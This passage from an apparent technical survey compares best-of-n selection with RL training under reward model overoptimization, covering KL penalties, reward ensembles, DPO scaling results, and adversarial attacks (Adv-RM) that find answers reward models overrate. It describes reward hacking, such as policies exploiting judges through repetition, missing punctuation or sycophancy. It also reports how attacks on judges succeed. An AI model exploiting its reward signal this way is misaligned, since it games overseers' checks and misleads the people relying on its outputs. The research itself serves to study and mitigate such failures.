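In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths to PPO. At any given KL divergence, a penalized run had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one, but its gold score was not measurably better. A stronger penalty only made training settle closer to the base policy, as stopping earlier would have done.

On a forum page where Leo Gao summarized the paper, the team explained that "equivalent to early stopping" means only that the gold curves overlap. They hadn't measured how far an early-stopped policy is from a penalized one. A commenter pointed out that the proxy scores differ, so the two kinds of training must produce different policies that the gold model rates equally. The team suggested, as one possible explanation, that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that the extra steps exploit the proxy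 further.

This finding is less certain than the paper's other findings. Gao and colleagues saw it again in other environments but also saw evidence that it disappears under other training settings. PPO itself also restrains the policy by penalizing large moves away from a recent version of the model. The team doesn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

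### Several judges instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and reproduced its main patterns. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human graders often disagree around 25% of the time or more.

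Their main question was whether several judges are harder to exploit than one. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways:

- the average score;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the average minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

If one judge badly overrates an answer, the average score still rises. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the answer. The variance penalty lowers the scores of answers on which the judges disagree.

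Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Generating that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took around 700 A100 GPU-hours. Without reversed labels, they found it hard to observe overoptimization within that range. With reversed labels, the gold score fell when answers were selected by a single judge or by the average of five, but not when they were selected by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a variance penalty. Compared with single judges, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% with reversed ones.

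Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score from several judges or penalizing variance among their scores reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single judge, removing it took a penalty twenty times larger, which also prevented much of the improvement.

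A safeguard that was sufficient for best-of-n wasn't sufficient for PPO on the same judges. It's not clear how much of this difference comes from the method and how much from the amount of optimization. Coste and colleagues calculated best-of-n's divergence with the usual formula, but for PPO they averaged half the square of the log ratio. That estimate is accurate when the two policies are close, but if every answer had a log ratio of 10, the true divergence would be 10 nats and the estimate would be 50. Their PPO curves run up to 150 on this scale, which can't be compared directly with best-of-n's 8.4 nats. They confirmed the rise and fall under both methods but didn't precisely measure how much more divergence PPO uses.

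They also compared the final answers by gold score. The table shows how often the variance-penalized ensemble beat a single judge when 25% of the labels were reversed.

| Proxy size | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The ensemble helped both methods at every size, and neither method consistently benefited more. These comparisons were between five judges and a single judge the same size as each of the five, so they don't show whether five small judges are better than one judge five times as large. Before this experiment, the OpenAI team had guessed on the forum that a simple ensemble would do much worse than a single model with the same total number of parameters.

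In the sample answers, best-of-n and PPO exploited the same kind of judge in different ways. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, best-of-n with a single judge returned one sentence that named the right airport and then added a garbled remark about flights from San Francisco. PPO with a single judge wrote a long paragraph that said several times that the airport is a major hub. Coste and colleagues report that PPO answers were typically very long and repetitive, while best-of-n answers were shorter.

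In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. But among Coste and colleagues' individual 44-million-parameter proxies, the one with the highest held-out error didn't overoptimize, whereas some with lower error did. Held-out error didn't predict which proxies would fail, though the differences in error were small.

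*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for PPO with a different family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. To save compute, it builds an ensemble from one network with three outputs, each of which scores the answer. This ensemble also reduced the decline.

### Training without a separate judge

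Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the policy on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts by rearranging the formula for the tilted policy:

score = τ × log of the probability ratio + a constant for the prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until its probability ratios predict which answers people preferred, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

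Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of τ. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When τ was small enough to allow large divergences, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods. The smallest policy declined almost at once, and the largest was the most stable. Policy size seems to matter more here than in the 2022 experiment. But in DPO a larger policy is also a larger judge, and Gao and colleagues found larger judges more robust.

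The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. These results therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show that trained policies follow a different curve from best-of-n.

The decline may also have a different cause. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a separate judge may overrate the new answers that the policy produces, but DPO never scores new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues argue that its objective leaves the probabilities of unseen answers largely undetermined. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of answers A and B, with A preferred in one and B in the other. Then the DPO loss is the same for a policy that gives each answer half the time as for one that always gives a third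 answer that nobody has rated.

They also found that, among policies of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's implicit scores in ranking human preferences did not predict the quality of its outputs. In PPE's fixed answer pools, however, pairwise accuracy predicted very well whether selection would do harm. This difference suggests that a test that works for selection may not work for training.

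### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their formal model assumes that gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that any given answer suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and at most K nats of KL divergence, no policy can raise the average gold score by more than

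σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K follows from Mroueh's results for normal scores. The limit involving M comes from counting answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

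The useful amount of optimization thus grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling M raises the useful amount by at most about 0.7 nats, which is also how much optimization doubling n adds. In this model, a developer gains nothing from raising n faster than the number of comparisons.

The model explains why gains run out but not why quality falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses a proxy equal to the expected gold score given the comparisons. Such a proxy doesn't overrate its chosen answers on average, so the gold score levels off under harder optimization. Gao and colleagues' proxies were learned networks without that guarantee.

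Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then repeated the analysis with tilting, which weights each answer in the pool in proportion to e^(score/τ).

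The table shows the fraction of the variation in peak gold score that is explained by a linear fit against √(log M), where 1 is a perfect fit. In the rows with noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
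| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse than growth in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy with exact labels, the fit figures under best-of-n are 0.571 for M and 0.803 for √M. But log M without the square root reaches 0.990, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fits better. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also tests only the part of the law that involves M, because each point uses the best n for that proxy.

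The close match between best-of-n and tilting is weaker evidence about training than it might seem, because both methods reweight the same 8,192 answers. Tilting can't make an answer more than 8,192 times as likely as before or produce one outside the pool, but training can do both. Aouad and colleagues leave tests on trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### When people do the grading

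A gold model has errors of its own. In an example from Gao and colleagues, best-of-n answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with "A sponge" at n = 10 (gold score 0.48) and with a description of potholes at n = 30,000 (gold score 0.55). Anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge, but the experiment counted the change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make correlated errors. If the gold model shares one of the proxy's mistakes, the gold score will not reflect the damage.

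In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter model to search the web and write answers with references. They first trained a base policy to imitate human demonstrations, then optimized it against the same reward model by best-of-64 sampling and, separately, by PPO with a KL penalty. They had people compare the two methods.

People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base policy's 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the base policy's 58% of the time. These are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as PPO. The KL divergence of best-of-64 from the base policy was at most 3.17 nats.

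The result doesn't show that best-of-n is better in general. Nakano and colleagues list several possible reasons for the result. Best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computation per question, and each attempt can visit different websites, so the judge chooses among answers based on different evidence. They had also trained the reward model mainly on answers from the base policy and from best-of-n, which may have made it more reliable on best-of-n's answers than on PPO's. PPO also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. The base policy needed tuning too, and improving it closed much of its initial gap with the PPO model.

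Gao and colleagues found the opposite order at the peak, where reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. The two results are compatible because WebGPT compared one setting of each method, while Gao and colleagues traced whole curves. A PPO run that stops before its peak or continues past it can easily do worse than best-of-64.

In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data and found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but they limit this finding to policies that haven't been trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. If the same limit applies to other gold models, the gold scores in the synthetic experiments are more reliable for best-of-n than for PPO.

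Human ratings can mislead too. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users preferred it in comparison tests, but it agreed with almost anything people told it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

WebGPT and the experiments by Gao and Coste all used PPO and learned reward models. They don't show how best-of-n compares with newer algorithms such as GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average of a group drawn for the same prompt. They also don't cover general language models prompted to act as graders. These graders often use coarse scales, where ties would limit best-of-n's divergence.

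Nakano and colleagues also combined the two methods by running best-of-n on the PPO model. People liked the results hardly any better than those of best-of-n on the base policy. One explanation is that both steps exploit the same judge, so the second adds its errors to those of the first. Another is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with fewer distinct answers to choose from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports a similar problem when a correctness check replaces the learned judge. After reinforcement learning, best-of-n gives worse results at large n. The paper's remedy is to train the policy to maximize the highest score among k answers instead of the average score of one, which encourages varied answers.

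## Arguments and measured policies: why equal KL divergence buys different results

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base policy, but not in which direction. Best-of-n makes high-scored answers more common and leaves answers with equal scores in their original proportions. Training can also change the proportions among answers with equal scores. A trained policy can therefore match best-of-n in both KL divergence and proxy score but have much lower or much higher true quality.

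### The case for selection

The argument that selection is safer comes from the comments on Buck Shlegeris's December 2022 blog post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. The post said that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seemed no worse than prompting or filtering as a way to get useful work from a model. The commenter davidad disagreed. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary text, however, the features raters look for, such as seeming well reasoned, are correlated with the features they care about, such as coherence. A model that has learned to predict text reproduces some of those correlations. In davidad's view, reinforcement learning then breaks them by optimizing for approval, while filtering finished outputs preserves them.

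The claim about filtering is right in one sense, because best-of-n reweights answers only by score quantile and so leaves Q(u), the average quality at each quantile, unchanged. If 70% of the base policy's answers at a given score are correct, then 70% of the answers best-of-n returns at that score are also correct.

But selection also preserves any fault in Q(u), including a drop in quality at the very top. Erik Jenner raised this objection in the same discussion, suspecting that filtering seems safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to match a trained model's ratings. Rohin Shah thought that failures at the extremes might be worse under selection. Training can raise scores by changing how the model produces answers, whereas selection can raise them only by picking more extreme draws.

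### The Gaussian example

Jenner illustrated the difference with two positively correlated normal variables. Choosing the draw with the highest value of one variable also tends to raise the other, but changing the distribution's parameters can raise one without raising the other. Suppose proxy score and true quality both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. On average, an answer's quality is then half its proxy score.

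The highest of 1,000 proxy scores averages 3.24. Selecting by score doesn't change the average quality at each score, so average quality rises to 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. The KL divergence is ln 1,000 − 999/1,000 = 5.91 nats.

Tilting shifts a standard normal distribution up by 1/τ, so a mean of 3.24 requires τ ≈ 0.309. Quality again rises half as much as the score, to 1.62. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared difference between their means, here 3.24²/2 = 5.25 nats.

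Now suppose that training raises the mean proxy score by 3.24 and leaves mean quality at zero. For a shift of a in the proxy mean and b in the quality mean, with correlation ρ, the KL divergence is

a²/2 + (b − ρa)²/(2(1 − ρ²)).

The first term is the KL divergence from raising the score, and the second is the KL divergence from changing the quality at each score. With a = 3.24, b = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 5.25 + 1.62²/1.5 = 7.00 nats.

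| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| Tilted policy | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| Shift in the proxy mean only | 3.24 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Worst shift at 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 0.63 | 5.91 |
| Best shift at 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 2.61 | 5.91 |

Removing the whole gain in quality takes only a third more KL divergence than the tilted policy. The last two rows come from setting the formula equal to 5.91 nats, which leaves 0.66 nats for the second term, enough to move average quality 0.99 points in either direction. Three policies can therefore have the same KL divergence and proxy score while their gains in quality differ fourfold. The example doesn't show which of them training would produce, and Jenner said he was unsure what changes RLHF makes in practice.

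### The reply from the tilted optimum

Shlegeris answered davidad that training with a KL penalty should end at the tilted policy, which, like best-of-n, favours answers purely by score. He therefore saw no general reason for it to exploit the judge more than best-of-n does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero. Two answers with the same score get the same probability ratio at that optimum, so tilting also preserves Q(u), which supports his argument.

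The penalty also steers an optimizer away from the proxy-only shift. At τ = 0.309, the tilted policy's penalized score is 3.24 − 0.309 × 5.25 = 1.62, while the shifted policy's is 3.24 − 0.309 × 7.00 = 1.08. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the general rule that any policy's penalized score falls short of the tilted policy's by τ times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. Here, that is 0.309 × 1.75 = 0.54.

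An example from Wahi shows that the two methods can give nearly the same results at the exact optimum, even when they lower quality. There are five possible answers, and the judge gives its highest scores to two rare, poor ones. The base policy's average quality is 0.31. At 1.68 nats, best-of-16 has an average quality of 0.63 and the tilted policy 0.62. At 3.9 nats, both have fallen to about 0.21, below the base policy's average.

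They can still differ if one score is far out of line with the rest. Another commenter, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. If all the sentences are equally likely under the base policy, keeping only those that score above 99 gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the adversarial one. The tilted policy already produces it half the time at τ ≈ 7,200, where the average score of the ordinary sentences has risen by only 0.12 points. Any τ that improves the ordinary sentences much makes the disastrous adversarial sentence almost certain, even though tilting preserves the quality at each score.

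### When training misses the optimum

Without a penalty, the reply no longer applies. In the Gaussian example, the tilted policy and the proxy-only shift have the same average score, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Dymetman makes the same point about judges that only accept or reject. Every policy that gives only accepted answers gets the maximum score, whether it repeats one answer or keeps the base policy's full variety. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking keeps exploits at their original share of the accepted answers, but an unpenalized policy could always produce them or never produce them and get the same score.

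Stopping training early also differs from choosing a larger penalty. Suppose plain gradient ascent on the penalized score, with τ = 0.309, directly adjusts the two means in the Gaussian example. The first steps raise only the proxy mean, because the score doesn't depend on the quality mean and the penalty is still negligible. When the proxy mean reaches 1.20, quality has risen by 0.18, whereas selection or tilting would have raised it by 0.60 at the same proxy score. If training continues, the penalty eventually raises quality to 1.62. A gradient method that measured its steps by KL divergence would follow the tilted policies throughout training. The example shows that early stopping can lose quality, but it doesn't show how much a language model would lose, because a language model's weights aren't a pair of means.

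A model may also be unable to represent the tilted policy. Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a model that divides a fixed amount of influence among three components. One makes answers both true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. Suppose they start with equal influence, each component's output has a standard deviation of 1, and the average outputs are 1, 1 and 1.1, respectively. Best-of-3 selection for persuasiveness raises average persuasiveness from 0.70 to 1.10 and average truth from 0.67 to 0.87. Training that can only reallocate influence gives all of it to the purely persuasive component, which also raises average persuasiveness to 1.10 but reduces truth to zero.

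Paul Christiano replied that this happens because the model can't represent the distribution that selection produces, and that with a KL penalty the mismatch can't arise any other way. Marks put little weight on the example. It predicts that best-of-n never reduces truth, but in real experiments best-of-n can overoptimize too.

Dymetman argues that limited models tend to concentrate on a few accepted answers when the penalty is weak. In one of his examples, the base policy has five possible answers and the judge accepts three. One candidate policy gives accepted answers 93% of the time, in their original proportions. A second gives them 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. If these were the only policies available, penalized training would select the second whenever τ is below about 0.064. If that single answer is an exploit, the exploit makes up 36% of accepted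 answers under the base policy, best-of-n or exact tilting, but 90% under the second candidate.

### KL divergence spent on irrelevant changes

Changes that affect neither score nor quality can also increase a policy's KL divergence. If the base policy opens 5% of its answers with "Certainly" and the trained policy always does, that change alone adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, nearly as much as best-of-64. Small changes in wording that average 0.02 nats per token add up to 4 nats over 200 tokens. Gao and colleagues give such changes as a reason not to compare methods by KL divergence. They add that a tiny but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

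They also point out that each training step starts from the policy left by the previous one. Suppose that 100 equal steps raise the proxy mean by 3.24 along the tilted path. Each policy is only 0.0005 nats from the previous one, and these divergences sum to 0.05 nats, but the final policy is 5.25 nats from the base. Limiting the size of each step, as PPO does, therefore does little to limit the policy's total distance from the base.

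Splitting a tilt into steps doesn't change the final policy if every step is exact. For example, ten successive tilts at τ = 10 give the same policy as one tilt at τ = 1. In practice, each step relies on a limited sample of answers, and the errors accumulate. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update preserves the proportions among equally rewarded answers, but sampling noise disturbs them.

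If two equally good answers each come up half the time, one batch may happen to contain more of the first, so training makes it slightly more common. The next batch may do the opposite. Neither answer has an advantage on average, but any single run can drift until one of them dominates. The paper proves that variety falls on average in a simplified form of training that rewards every sample equally, under a condition on how variety changes during each update. The result holds even if training penalizes every sample, although that tends to make common answers less likely. The paper proposes penalizing changes to the mix of correct answers, which leaves training freer to increase their total share.

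*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a stronger result for a simple model with several good answers and one bad one. With small enough steps and no KL penalty, both GRPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE eventually settle on a single answer with probability 1. The proof uses the fact that the more common an answer already is, the larger its expected boost. An exploit would therefore tend to take over if it starts as the most common accepted answer, and to become rarer if it starts as a small minority of the accepted answers.

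*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so common outcomes lose their advantage.

### How an exploit can spread between prompts

Best-of-n samples independently for each prompt, so finding an exploit on one prompt doesn't make it more likely on the next. A trained model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that rewards an exploit on one prompt can make it more common on others.

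Suppose that on 1% of prompts, 10% of the base policy's answers contain an exploit that always gets the top score, and that on all other prompts, one answer in a million does. Best-of-16 returns the exploit 81% of the time on the susceptible prompts and 0.0016% of the time on the others, or about 0.8% overall. Training with 256 answers per step, each to a randomly chosen prompt, would sample the exploit about once every four steps, compared with once in about 3,900 steps without the susceptible prompts. If the model generalized the exploit across prompts, it could become common on those where the base policy almost never produced it.

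This spread comes from the way a network generalizes, not from the objective, since the exact tilted policy treats each prompt separately. Jenner suggested that a model might have partly separate mechanisms for producing true answers and for producing highly rated ones, and that RLHF could strengthen only the second. He offered this as a plausible story, without evidence that such mechanisms exist.

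Wahi reports an example from prompt optimization, in which an automated search revises the instructions a model receives with every input. One revision raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. A single edit to a shared instruction spread the exploit across inputs without changing the weights. Best-of-n selection can also carry information between prompts, for example if a developer tunes n on one set of prompts and reuses it on another, but it doesn't change what the base policy writes.

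### Measured differences between the policies

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first was fine-tuned only on example answers. The second applied best-of-16 selection to the first model's answers, and the third was made by training the first model further using PPO with a KL penalty. The second and third versions used the same kind of learned judge. GPT-4 assessed quality by comparing each version's answers with reference answers.

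To measure variety, the team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The PPO model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the base policy's. A third measure, based on logical contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. The published comparison of summaries of the same post doesn't include best-of-16.

Kirk and colleagues do include best-of-16 when they compare one summary each of many different posts. The PPO model's summaries were slightly less varied than the base policy's, while those from best-of-16 were as varied or more so. Best-of-16 also uses a judge, so using a judge can't by itself explain the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF pulls answers to different prompts towards a common style. That fits the idea that training carries habits from one prompt to another, but a common style isn't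 necessarily an exploit.

A larger KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of answers to the same post. Exact tilting should return to the base policy, and so to its greater variety, as the penalty grows, so this is direct evidence that these PPO runs didn't behave like the tilted policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes some of the variety lost in training with correctness checks to the direction of the usual KL penalty. If a policy drops outputs that hold half of the base policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its KL divergence from the base policy is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite. The paper therefore uses penalties that make the model keep rehearsing its original answers.

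On quality, neither method always won in Kirk and colleagues' tests.

| Test | Relation to training data | Order by GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Similar | Best-of-16, PPO, base |
| Summaries of news articles | Different | Best-of-16, PPO, base |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | Similar | PPO, best-of-16, base |
| AlpacaEval instructions | Different | PPO, best-of-16, base |
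| Multi-step instructions | Very different | PPO, best-of-16, base |

The judge for summaries transferred well from Reddit posts to news, ranking 75.8% of pairs correctly on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. Kirk and colleagues attribute best-of-16's drop in quality on news to the base policy, whose summaries got worse. On the multi-step instructions, PPO lost less of its quality than the other methods did, so training can spread both useful behaviour and exploits to new prompts. The main comparison shows that the resulting policies differ. It used only one value of n and one penalty strength, and didn't match the methods by KL divergence or proxy score, so it doesn't show that the policies would differ at equal KL divergence.

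*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that changes spread between prompts. It compared reinforcement learning on mathematics-style questions with drawing the same number of answers from the base model, using a Llama model and a Qwen model. It counted the different final answers to each question, with a separate count for questions the model had not yet solved. It reports that the loss of variety spreads from one question to others. If every answer to a question is wrong, a correctness check gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, so any narrowing on that question must come from training on other questions. The experiment measured variety, so it doesn't establish that exploits of a learned judge spread in the same way.

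Dymetman cites several studies in which training against a correctness check made a single answer more likely to be right but made a large set of answers less likely to include a right one, sometimes less likely than under the base model. The tilted policy never lowers the probability of a correct answer to any question, so it can't lower the chance of finding one in k attempts. Those trained models must therefore have differed from the tilted policy on at least some of the tested questions.

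These departures from the optimum don't show that training breaks the link between score and quality as badly as davidad feared. Shlegeris pointed out that Gao and colleagues found similar gold scores at equal proxy scores. In the Gaussian example, losing the entire gain in quality multiplies the divergence by only 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.33. For that loss to cause a tenfold increase, roughly the difference between the methods in the 2022 experiment, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. Most of the extra divergence therefore probably came from changes that had little effect on either score.

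Davidad replied that the gold score in such experiments corresponds to a human rater's click. His concern was the gap between that click and what a group of experts would conclude after long deliberation. A direct test would have careful graders compare the quality of base-policy and trained-policy answers with the same proxy score. Because best-of-n selects answers only by proxy score, it doesn't change the average quality at a given score, so any difference would come from training.

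## Attack-and-retrain experiments: does hardening a judge against single inputs help under selection and training?

Adversarial training is a common response to attacks that fool an image classifier. Developers add the inputs that fooled the model to its training data with correct labels, then train it again. For a judge, this means collecting overrated answers and training the judge to score them lower. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tried this, and reinforcement learning against the retrained judge kept improving a policy for two to three times as many steps as before. The paper reports no best-of-n results. Those results might not have been a good guide to how the judge performs in training, because in other experiments the best judges for selecting answers were some of the worst for training.

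### Finding answers that a judge overrates

The paper's method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. This model gets a high reward when the target judge scores its answer above average for the prompt but a second judge scores it very low. The low second score suggests that the target judge's score is wrong, so the search needs no human ratings.

Smaller disagreements between judges are much less informative. In a synthetic experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attacking model's answers but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Safeguards that penalize every disagreement, like the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested, may therefore mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary answers.

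Bukharin's group attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test for judges. An attack succeeds if the judge prefers the attacking model's answer to one that human raters think is better. Four people rated 50 samples from each method. The table gives the success rates.

| Judge | Adv-RM | Word substitution | Overlong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
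| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Word substitution, an older attack on text classifiers, replaces words with synonyms. Overlong training is ordinary reinforcement learning against the judge, run for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

One of three judges overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, another long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third answers without punctuation. Attacks on one judge worked poorly or not at all on the others.

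The synthetic experiment also used a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the answer's judge score is above average and its gold score is almost two standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, while overlong training succeeded about 1% of the time. The overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A dedicated search can therefore find a judge's worst errors almost every time, even when ordinary training rarely finds them.

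The attacker in Adv-RM is itself a trained policy, so Adv-RM isn't a pure pointwise attack. The attacker starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Bukharin's group later trains against the hardened judges, and learns from its own samples, so it finds flaws that reinforcement learning can reach from that starting point. A gradient-based search, like the one Kwa and colleagues ran, can find strings that no model would plausibly write, and teaching a judge to reject those might improve training less.

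### Retraining the judge

Bukharin's group keeps only the attacks that the target judge scores above average and on which the two judges disagree unusually strongly. Each attack becomes the rejected answer in a new comparison, and the preferred answer is an ordinary one to the same prompt that also scores above average. No person checks these labels, which the group trusts because the attack has a high success rate.

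The group added about 1,000 such comparisons to the original data, trained a new judge from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 comparisons made the policies trained against the judge worse. The group suggests that the attacking model's answers are too similar to one another, so the judge overfits to them.

The attack's failure shows that the judge resists this attack, but a different one might succeed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes machine learning defences as either broken or not yet seriously attacked. Adv-RM also can't find a flaw that both judges share, because it depends on their disagreement. The group retrained only judges with 8 billion parameters, not the three leading judges it attacked.

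### Longer training, slightly better results

In the synthetic experiment, policies trained against hardened judges reached a slightly higher gold score than those trained against ordinary judges, and their scores fell much less afterwards. The hardened judges matched or beat two kinds of ensemble. In a second experiment, where the judges were trained on human preference data, policies stayed above their starting quality for two to three times as many steps when trained against a hardened judge as when trained against an ordinary one.

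Most of the benefit is more room for error in deciding when to stop training. This helps developers who can't measure true quality, but those who already know when to stop gain little. Two rounds of Adv-RM bring the total compute to 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

Some of the improvement is possible without an attack. Another method, RRM, adds comparisons in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt. Bukharin's group found it a strong competitor, although training against the Adv-RM judges was still more stable. Part of the gain may come from showing a judge obviously bad answers, whether or not an attack was used to find them.

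It is also unclear why the attacking model's answers help, since ordinary training rarely produces answers that bad. Milder versions of the same flaws might cause the usual decline in quality, but the experiments don't test this.

In the second experiment, two language models and a reward model graded the trained policies on 128 prompts. These graders could miss exploits that people would notice. Human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter judge, but Llama 405B, one of the two language models, confirmed only 24%. The gap is partly due to a strict rule that counted a language model's verdict only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

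### How much best-of-n would have revealed

The n-fold limit gives a rough idea of what a best-of-n test would have shown. Suppose one in 100,000 of the base policy's answers is of the kind the attacker found. Best-of-512 returns such an answer at most about 0.5% of the time. On 128 prompts, there is about a 52% chance that none of the 65,536 draws is such an answer. The original judge, which the attacker fools almost every time, would look nearly the same as the hardened one.

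If the base policy produced a flawed answer once in every 1,000 samples, best-of-512 could return one up to 40% of the time, and the test would be much more sensitive. The paper doesn't report the actual rate. Nonsense in the middle of an answer is presumably very rare for a model trained to follow instructions, but missing punctuation may be more common.

For flaws this rare, hardening can't improve best-of-n results by much, because best-of-n rarely selected answers that exploited them. Hardening could still make the results worse if the new training data disturbed the judge's ranking of ordinary answers. For selection, how hardening affects the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore matters more than the attack's success rate.

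### Does hardening cost accuracy?

In image classification, defences against attack tend to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites DensePure, which had the best guaranteed robustness in 2022 but classified only 84% of ordinary images correctly. Undefended models had reached that accuracy four years earlier.

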